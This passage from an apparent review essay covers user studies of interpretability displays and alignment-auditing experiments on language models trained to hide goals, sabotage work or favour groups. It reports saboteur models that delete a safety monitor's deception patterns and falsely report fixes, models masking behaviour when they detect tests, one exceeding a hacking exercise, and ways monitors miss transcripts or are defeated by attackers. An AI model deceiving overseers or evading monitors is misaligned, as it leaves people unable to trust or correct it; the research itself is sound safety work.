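The scores are even worse than they look, because two of the five options on each question counted as correct, so guessing would score 40%. The researchers had expected interactive tools to make people think harder, but the groups using them did no better than the groups with static charts and found the work more tiring. One participant complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles".

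The group without a tool still had some code for producing charts, links to more, and hints they could open. They had to work for what the other groups received ready-made, and they spent at least four times as long on the questions. The experiment therefore shows that ready-made charts can lead people to stop too early, but not that people understand a model better if they never see an explanation. Each question also included a wrong answer that looked obviously correct on the charts, which made the test especially hard for people who relied on them.

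In this study, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, by contrast, people who felt sure they understood the charts read them more accurately (0.49). The results probably differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. The survey mostly asked people to read something off a chart, such as which feature ranked third, and people can usually tell whether they have done that correctly. It is harder to tell whether a conclusion about the model follows from the chart.

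This experiment is also the closest of these studies to a test of LIT, because the What-If Tool is LIT's predecessor and comes from the same group at Google. Wexler used PAIR's mailing list, *lit-annoucements*, to recruit LIT users for a study in July 2022. None of the list's seven posts, the last from September 2023, includes results, so it is unclear whether the team ever finished or published a controlled study. The evidence for LIT still comes mainly from its developers' own case studies.

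### Physicians with similar cases and an editor

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) reports a more encouraging result with a model that sorts heartbeats on an electrocardiogram into four types. The model is right 98.3% of the time overall but only about 70% on the two rarest types, which together make up 3.5% of the data. For each new heartbeat, the interface shows the training examples with the most similar activations, along with their correct types. Users can also change the heartbeat's shape and see how the model's output changes.

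Fourteen physicians thought aloud while using this interface and a baseline that highlighted the important parts of the signal. With the baseline, they often convinced themselves that the model's wrong predictions were right. Some abandoned a correct first assessment and searched the signal for something to justify the model's answer. With the similar cases shown in the interface, they could judge whether the model was uncertain because the heartbeat was ambiguous or because the model had learned the wrong thing. They used the editor to form and test guesses about the model's reasoning.

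Thinking aloud shows how people reason, which a test score can't do, but it measures less precisely how often they are right. The physicians also had the advantage of being able to read a heartbeat themselves, so they could compare the model's output with their own judgment. Users looking at features inside a language model usually have no independent judgment to compare.

### Reasoning traces, AI-written explanations and patching

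Three recent studies tested displays designed for language models. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) displays the long text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. A second model divides the text into labelled phases, such as exploring a solution and checking it, and summarises each one. ReTrace shows the phases as nested boxes or along a timeline. Eighteen people each studied three texts by DeepSeek-R1, one in each layout and one as plain text.

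Participants rated ReTrace's displays 8 out of 10 for usefulness and the plain text 4, and all but one preferred a display. With the displays, they also wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and estimated more accurately how much of the text the model had spent on checking. Both measures are biased towards ReTrace, because its displays already contain summaries and show the share of each phase. Participants judged whether the model's final answer was correct about equally well in every format, with 16 or 17 of 18 right, because the problems were easy.

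Participants rated the timeline the easiest format, but with it only 8 of 18 correctly found the step at which the model became confident in its answer, compared with 11 using plain text and 13 using the boxes. With so few participants, these differences may be due to chance. Even someone who reads the text perfectly may be wrong about the model, because the text a reasoning model writes often omits things that influenced its answer. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the texts are faithful.

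Eighteen computer science undergraduates tested ELIA, the web application that adds AI-written explanations to heatmaps and circuit graphs. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* reports that novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant, which the paper interprets as a sign that ELIA lowers the barrier for beginners. This is weak evidence, because scores near 100% in every group may mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a gap. With 18 people, a measured correlation of 0.30 is also compatible with a true one from about −0.2 to 0.7. Comparing novices with experts also doesn't show what the AI-written text contributed, which would require a group that saw the same displays without it.

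The students' favourite display was a three-dimensional PCA plot, which got the top median rating for clarity, but they had no way to see how much of the data it left out.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people without AI training intervene in large models such as Llama 3.1 70B. It shows the logit lens as a grid of words, and the user can drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's to copy the activation across, which is called activation patching. For example, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the user copies in an activation from the middle of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model predicts "Paris", so that activation must carry information about which landmark the sentence names.

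Sixty-one people used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a teaching tool built on GPT-2, and then took a 13-question test on how language models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. This difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with PatchLens users scoring anywhere from 2.8 questions lower to 0.3 higher. Yet the PatchLens group rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30. They also found the work less demanding, and 21 of 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group.

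A real investigation requires writing prompts, and the test did not measure whether people learned anything true from doing so. An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students suggests that drawing a firm conclusion is harder than finding something interesting. Nine of the ten who finished the exercise found possible signs of interesting behaviour with the logit lens. One gave a model pairs such as "king: queen" followed by "pilot:", and saw "steward" rank highly in several intermediate layers, although the final layer predicted "co", presumably for "copilot". This could reflect a gender stereotype, but the student didn't know how to get from one prompt to a firm conclusion about the model's general behaviour.

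### Do these results apply to experts?

Most of these tasks are small. Unlike an online worker, an engineer debugging a model they built knows the data, has days instead of minutes, and finds out when a fix doesn't work. On this view, the studies mainly show the mistakes that beginners make.

The two studies by Kaur's teams answer part of this objection, because their participants were practitioners and still made these mistakes. In the 2024 study, people with more experience with machine learning or explanation tools were no less likely to settle for a plausible answer, although those who had spent more hours with such tools fell slightly less often for the answer that looked obvious on the chart. In the 2020 survey, people with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

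The rest of the objection still holds, because none of these practitioners was working on their own model. The 11 people Kaur's team observed in 2020 rated their familiarity with the census data at 2 out of 7 on average, and participants in the 2024 experiment received the same $25 gift card however well they did. The best evidence about people testing their own product is still the CheckList session with Microsoft's sentiment team. The session had no comparison group, but anyone can rerun a failing test case, so its value depends much less on how someone interprets a display.

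### Design choices with evidence behind them

Showing similar cases has the most support, since it helped in two quite different studies, Hase and Bansal's prediction tests and the interviews with physicians. But both studies used models with a small set of possible answers, and what counts as a similar case is less obvious for a long chatbot reply.

Some evidence also supports letting users edit inputs, especially when the tool gives them a reason to make a particular edit. The physicians started from an expectation about how a heartbeat should look, and CheckList's users had a list of capabilities to work through. Interaction alone doesn't seem to help, since users of the What-If Tool could also edit records and still scored about as well as guessing. A text box that asks for a prediction before showing the model's answer would be an easy way to encourage users to start from an expectation,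 but none of these studies tested one. The closest is the tool from Nuthalapati and colleagues, which makes users state a conclusion before it draws the chart used to check it.

ReTrace shows that a structured overview with the original wording underneath reduces the effort of finding things in long texts. It is unknown whether such an overview also helps people catch a model's mistakes, and testing that would require harder problems than the ones in the study.

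The evidence on tutorials is mixed. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten practitioners. Most of them used a new tool successfully but struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. The paper argues that every interpretability tool should include a well-designed tutorial. But the people in the 2020 survey had a tutorial, and hardly any could explain the score axis. Designers could instead put an explanation of the score next to the chart and add a question or two to check that the user understands it.

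## Auditing experiments: can the tools find a hidden behaviour?

An auditing experiment tests whether a set of tools helps an investigator find a fault in a language model. Researchers train a fault into a model, train the model not to reveal it, and give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. The researchers then count how often investigators find the fault with each set of tools. In a real audit, no one knows beforehand what faults the model has, so these experiments are the main evidence on which tools are worth using.

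### Four teams and a model with a secret goal

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that did whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a model's replies during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditor has to find the goal behind all the odd behaviour, not just notice an instance of it, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

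Four teams tried to find the model's hidden goal. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

This is weaker evidence for white-box tools than it seems. The winners had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes at this game depended crucially on the data. The sample is also tiny. If one of the four teams had been bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

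The researchers told VentureBeat that two techniques had worked. The first used sparse autoencoders, which revealed features that were active when the model was considering its hidden goal, even on innocuous questions. The second was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught the model to conceal the goal when writing as the assistant but not when writing as the user, so the user messages sometimes revealed it. The second technique requires control over the prompt format but no access to activations.

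People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An Anthropic team therefore built an investigator agent, which *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes. The agent won the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the team ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The team had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rate may overstate how well it would do on other models.

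### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A single game with a single hidden goal can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every reply. Others appear only in certain situations, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

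Four models were trained to show each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had shown it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. In their summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that without this step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. After the stronger training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

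The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made up to ten guesses. An AI judge counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of target model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

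Allowing ten guesses makes success easier. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

| Tools | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, automated | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, automated | 51.6% |
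| The same three tools without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. In the automated versions of the first three tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. Petri, a separate program, stages test conversations, and the agent received the 50 most worrying transcripts.

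The automated tools only did what the agent could have done by hand, one prompt at a time. When the agent used the three tools by hand, they were no better than plain chat, but automating them added between 16 and 23 percentage points. The benefit therefore came from trying many different prompts.

That benefit also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. A model that learned a hidden behaviour from documents will probably reveal it when asked to write a document. Nobody knows whether a fault that arose without being planted would be as easy to find.

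### White-box tools in AuditBench

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect, compared with plain chat, also varied with the kind of model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
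| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These changes almost cancel out, but much of the harm came from honesty steering. This tool pushes the model's activations in a direction calculated from honest and dishonest replies, and shows the agent the steered reply beside the normal one. The other four tools averaged about three points better than plain chat. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

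Some tools helped far more on particular models than they did on average. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With plain chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two automated black-box tools. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one, so these results may somewhat overstate how well the tools work.

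No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. But when the agent made the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They ran each tool on the target models, and an AI judge decided whether the output contained information about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for this gap.

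The agent often doesn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it could choose how the target's reply began, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing new.

A tool can also distract the agent from better ideas. Honesty-steered models often admit to faults they don't have, and the agent spent its time following up these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with plain chat, but they found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

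Finally, finding a clue is easier than working out what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who knew about the cheating would see why these were relevant, but the agent didn't know, and asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described the planted behaviour, a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

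This last reason is also a criticism of testing tools without an investigator. The judge can compare the output with the right answer, so it can spot a connection that an investigator would have to think of unaided. Many published examples of interpretability tools have the same weakness, because the reader learns what the tool found before looking at the display.

### Finding the goal without the training data

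Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, had more success with the model from the 2025 game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this target model to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

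In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded without access to training data 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders, and under 3% of the time when it had only other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, generated descriptions of the activations throughout the reply, and found that they described the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

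The autoencoder's training text contained nothing about the fictional Oxford study. This matters because the incriminating data in a real model may be extremely rare or may not exist. The autoencoder's starting weights were a copy of the target's, so they already contained knowledge of the study, but anyone auditing their own model could start the same way.

The agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. Output from one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to choose, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded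 by hand, but the change favours tools that read internals.

The autoencoders did not help when the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. The agent searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. When it could also search the data from later stages, it did worse, because it assumed that the fault had started in those stages and searched mainly there.

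### A test with saboteurs and harmless models

In January 2026, Anthropic tested the audit that it runs on its own models before releasing them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless versions for comparison. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. When one of them had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and reported that the problem was fixed.

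An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, with scores, summaries and an overall report. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

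The automated report alone would have exposed only one of the three. The agent had correctly flagged sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but this evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of results. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, too close to 2 for anyone to notice. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

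The saboteurs were harder to pick out because the harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells. Scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from the released version of Sonnet 4.5. In other ways the test was easy, because the saboteurs sometimes committed blatant sabotage, occasionally stated their intentions in their private reasoning, and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model that only makes plausible mistakes, or one that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over.

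### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A fault planted by brief extra training can leave unusually clear traces. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a word secret, activation oracles can find the word by looking for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that naturally occurring behaviour usually offers no such clue. Gemma, for instance, misread a function because of its parameter names, which were an ordinary part of the prompt. This may explain why activation oracles and both kinds of autoencoder, all of which had helped in auditing games, didn't help Claude predict which edits would change such behaviour. That test differs from an audit because Claude was given a proposed cause to judge, whereas an auditor first has to notice that something is wrong.

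Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a real model's behaviour, including the switch to Russian. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In the Russian case, an investigator without the autoencoders might therefore also have thought to search the training data for badly translated examples.

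In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that the method used to plant a behaviour affects how easily tools can detect it. (A model organism is a model with a deliberately planted behaviour.) They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed the habit about equally often, but white-box tools could detect it much more easily in some versions than in others.

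In the most realistic method, the researchers added the habit to the data for one of the original model's training stages, instead of adding a separate stage at the end. Habits trained in this way were often among the hardest to detect. Training a second model on the first one's replies passed the habit on and usually hid it even better. Otherwise, no method was consistently easier or harder across habits, models and tools. All of these models had only about a billion weights, but the results suggest that the usual test models make white-box tools look more effective than they are.

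Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for whether to buy a car. Their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. After the researchers retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so damage can also make a tool look worse than it is.

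There is also no simple correction for the damage. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in other models and had an agent audit 163 of them. Models that recommended lower doses for Asian patients revealed more about the bias if they had better medical knowledge, but models that diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis too readily revealed less if they had better chat quality. The best predictor of whether the agent would succeed using prompts alone was how often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so a model that states its bias openly hardly needs a special tool.

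### Designing tools for agents

LIT's displays rely on colour, position and linked selections, which suit a person at a screen. An investigator agent usually works with text, so a tool for agents has to return text and be selective. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder tool collected the 50 strongest features at every token of 50 general prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output too long and noisy to be useful, so another model removed the tokens whose features had no common theme. This filter can also remove the one odd feature that matters, which a person looking at a full display could notice.

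Tools for agents can also do more work per request, because an agent can easily read dozens of prompts and replies at each step, which a person would struggle to do. The automated tools in AuditBench made use of this. Natural language autoencoders also suit agents because their descriptions are plain text, which an agent can search, group and summarise across many activations.

Agents need help with memory and with managing their effort. The AuditBench agent keeps a research log and a separate list of suspected behaviours. The agent in the medical experiment had 15 turns and used two each time it called a white-box tool, so it had to choose between looking inside the model and asking two more questions. The saboteur test showed that an agent's report should direct human readers to the worst individual transcripts as well as give averages.

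Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less of this help. That is plausible, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model, but even a more capable agent can't get information from a tool that doesn't provide it. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each of their three tools, and the tools still didn't help on natural behaviour.

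It is also uncertain how well results from agents apply to people. Agents can repeat an audit thousands of times, which no group of human experts could do. But *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that agents sometimes fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that ranks low in AuditBench could therefore still be useful to an experienced researcher, but testing this would require new games with human teams.

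## From "nothing was found" to "the model is safe"

Unlike the researchers in an auditing experiment, a developer preparing to release a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault, and often has only a search that turned up nothing. To conclude from such a search that the model lacks a particular fault, the developer has to accept five premises:

1. The inputs examined include some that would trigger the behaviour.
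2. The display is faithful to what the model computed.
3. The behaviour would leave a visible sign in that display.
4. The person or agent looking at the display would recognise the sign.
5. The model acts the same way when someone is examining it.

All five have to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it do, the search would expose an existing fault only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

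### Did the inputs include a trigger?

Suppose investigators draw *n* prompts at random from ordinary use, and the model misbehaves on none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 random prompts with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of prompts. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 prompts has a 97% chance of not appearing in 300 random prompts, and investigators would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If users sent the model a million prompts a day, the behaviour would appear about 100 times a day.

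Targeted prompts and white-box tools can improve these odds a lot or not at all. The table uses made-up numbers for the same fault and the same 300 prompts.

| Search | Chance of detection per prompt | Chance of missing the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random prompts | 0.01% | 97% |
| Prompts on which the behaviour is 10 times as common | 0.1% | 74% |
| Prompts on which it is 100 times as common | 1% | 5% |
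| Prompts on the wrong topic | 0 | 100% |
| White-box tool that detects half of all internal signs, with a sign on 5% of random prompts | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Same tool, with a sign only when the behaviour occurs | 0.005% | 98.5% |

The targeted search works only if the investigators have roughly guessed what triggers the behaviour. For the white-box search to work, the model's activations must show some trace of the fault even on prompts where it behaves well. In the 2025 auditing game, features linked to the model's hidden goal were active even on innocuous questions. But if a fault stays inactive until its trigger appears, reading activations on other prompts can't reveal it.

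Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. In coherent misalignment, harmful aims influence most of what the model does, while in context-dependent misalignment, only certain inputs trigger them. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous but easier to find.

A test in the same document shows how an audit can miss a fault that appears only in certain contexts. Researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's audit did not detect the fault, but the monitor that reads transcripts of the company's internal use flagged the harmful behaviour, and the tools that check training data flagged the examples that had taught the model to do this.

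Monitoring real use removes the need to guess triggers in advance. If the monitor catches a share *s* of real cases, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). A million clean transcripts and a monitor that catches 80% of cases would give a bound of about 4 in a million. However, the bound applies only to the kind of use in the sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines 43 runs of a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access. In nine of them, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, 13 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, but a million ordinary chats might never show it.

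Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitor several chances to catch it. Its calculation assumes a model that attacks at each of *n* good opportunities with probability 1/*n*, the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack. When *n* is large, such a model never attacks 37% of the time, attacks once 37% of the time and attacks repeatedly 26% of the time. Anthropic points out that a single attack is less likely than the other two outcomes combined. But the cases with no attack do no harm, and when the model does attack, it attacks only once 58% of the time. That share is even higher at lower attack rates. The argument therefore gives little reassurance about rare attacks that need to succeed only once.

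### Is the display faithful and complete?

A display can do well in faithfulness tests on ordinary prompts and still leave out what matters on an unusual one. For example, an attribution graph of a scrambled request for malware consisted mostly of error nodes. Such omissions are a bigger obstacle to ruling out faults than to finding them. A display can help find a fault if it is right about that fault, which an experiment can then confirm, but ruling one out requires a display that includes everything relevant that the model computed. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes its field as good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise".

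Investigators can partly make up for this by using several tools. Two tools that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if their failures are independent, but 30% if they miss the same ones. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders both learn by reconstructing activations, so they may miss some of the same faults. Searching the training data or testing edited prompts fails for different reasons, so either is probably a better second check than another way of reading the same activations.

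### Would the fault leave a sign?

Some faults can be mistaken for limited ability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, describes a test in which an automated audit correctly identified seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had induced with hidden instructions. One of the three it missed was such a fault, a tendency to hold back on research tasks. A model that overlooks a bug produces the same code whether it does so on purpose or by accident. Its activations may differ, but only if the decision to hold back is a separate computation that the tool can pick out.

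There is some reason to expect such a computation in a model that pursues a hidden goal across many situations, because the model would have to keep working out whether it had an opportunity and whether anyone would notice, even when it didn't act. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a habit that involves no planning.

Investigators can test whether a display would reveal a particular kind of fault by planting a similar one in a copy of the model. If the display misses the planted fault, finding nothing in the original model is little evidence that the model is free of such faults. Finding nothing is stronger evidence if the display shows the planted fault, though planted faults are often easier to detect than naturally occurring ones.

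### Would anyone recognise it?

Even with a clear sign on the screen, practitioners misread charts, and agents in AuditBench saw relevant features without working out what they meant. In large collections of transcripts, a sign can also get lost among harmless text. Anthropic's April document reports how often its monitors flagged a difficult set of 20 test transcripts:

| Material given to the monitor | Earlier monitor | Monitor that reasons in writing first |
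| --- | --- | --- |
| The transcript alone | 90% | 87% |
| With 200,000 harmless tokens before it | 68% | 63% |
| With 200,000 harmless tokens before and after it | 5% | 32% |

Anthropic considers the last row less realistic because in practice it runs the monitor many times in each transcript. But a deliberate effort to escape detection was even more successful. An employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system, and the monitors caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy.

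A developer can respond by searching much more material and checking the search against known cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the company had overlooked, in which the model had internet access. The company then ran a simple scan on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

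Finding the four known cases again is good evidence that the search worked at all, but weak evidence about how many cases it would miss. A search that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. The people who designed the search also already knew what those four looked like.

### Does the model act the same when examined?

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on one of Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour, but it had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The score rose to about 8%. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda uses this as his main example of useful interpretability work, partly because the method was so simple.

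The example undermines any clean result that doesn't account for the model's awareness of being tested, including one from a white-box tool. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may never compute the harmful plan during the test, so its activations would contain no plan to find.

Anthropic used a similar kind of steering on Mythos Preview. Cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions rose modestly, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose misalignment that appears only in realistic situations. It also didn't apply the steering in its most realistic tests. It relies mainly on transcripts of real internal use, where there is no test for the model to recognise, but these contain fewer extreme or hostile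 situations than tests do.

Even a good result can be hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested in the hacking exercise, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or awareness of being tested.

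### Why faults are easier to find than to rule out

One confirmed example is enough to show that a fault exists, while showing that it doesn't exist requires a claim about every input the model might receive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain fault, and that a search would find it 59% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault falls to

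(0.1 × 0.41) / (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 4.4%

The 0.99 allows for a 1% chance that a model without the fault would set off a false alarm that survives follow-up tests. If the search does report a fault, the chance that it is real rises to

(0.1 × 0.59) / (0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 87%

Investigators can then raise the 87% further by reproducing the behaviour, editing the prompt or looking for a cause in the training data. After that, it no longer matters whether the tool that gave them the idea was reliable. For example, descriptions of activations suggested why Claude was switching to Russian, and investigators could check this against the faulty training examples themselves. A clean result gives investigators no such lead, so they can only search again with different inputs or tools.

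Google DeepMind's team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security hole into monitoring code, for example, the team wants to find out whether the model was scheming or confused. That is harder than showing the model wrote the code, but much easier than showing it has no hidden goals, because investigators can compare specific explanations of a single event. If they suspect the model misread an instruction, they can reword the instruction and see whether the security hole disappears.

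### How Anthropic's risk reports use this evidence

Anthropic doesn't claim that its interpretability tools can show a model to be safe. For the February report on Opus 4.6, its researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad range of contexts, but did not think it was likely to catch goals that were inactive in the contexts studied. It also wrote that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment, and compared this to neuroscientists' current inability to rule out deception in people. Its conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible" therefore also relied on the model's training, limited capabilities, track record and monitoring.

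Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case into eight claims. One is that severe misalignment across a broad range of inputs is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and another is that the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment is low. The report's stated limitations include that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, that they may recognise tests more often, and that context-dependent faults may be harder to find.

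In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of these claims for current models but finds some of the arguments weak. He thinks the claim about context-dependent misalignment rests mainly on past experience. He also points out that the context that triggers the misalignment could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. This objection is serious because a model with that trigger could behave well throughout an audit and still misbehave widely in real use. On awareness of testing, he finds the evidence from natural language autoencoders somewhat reassuring.

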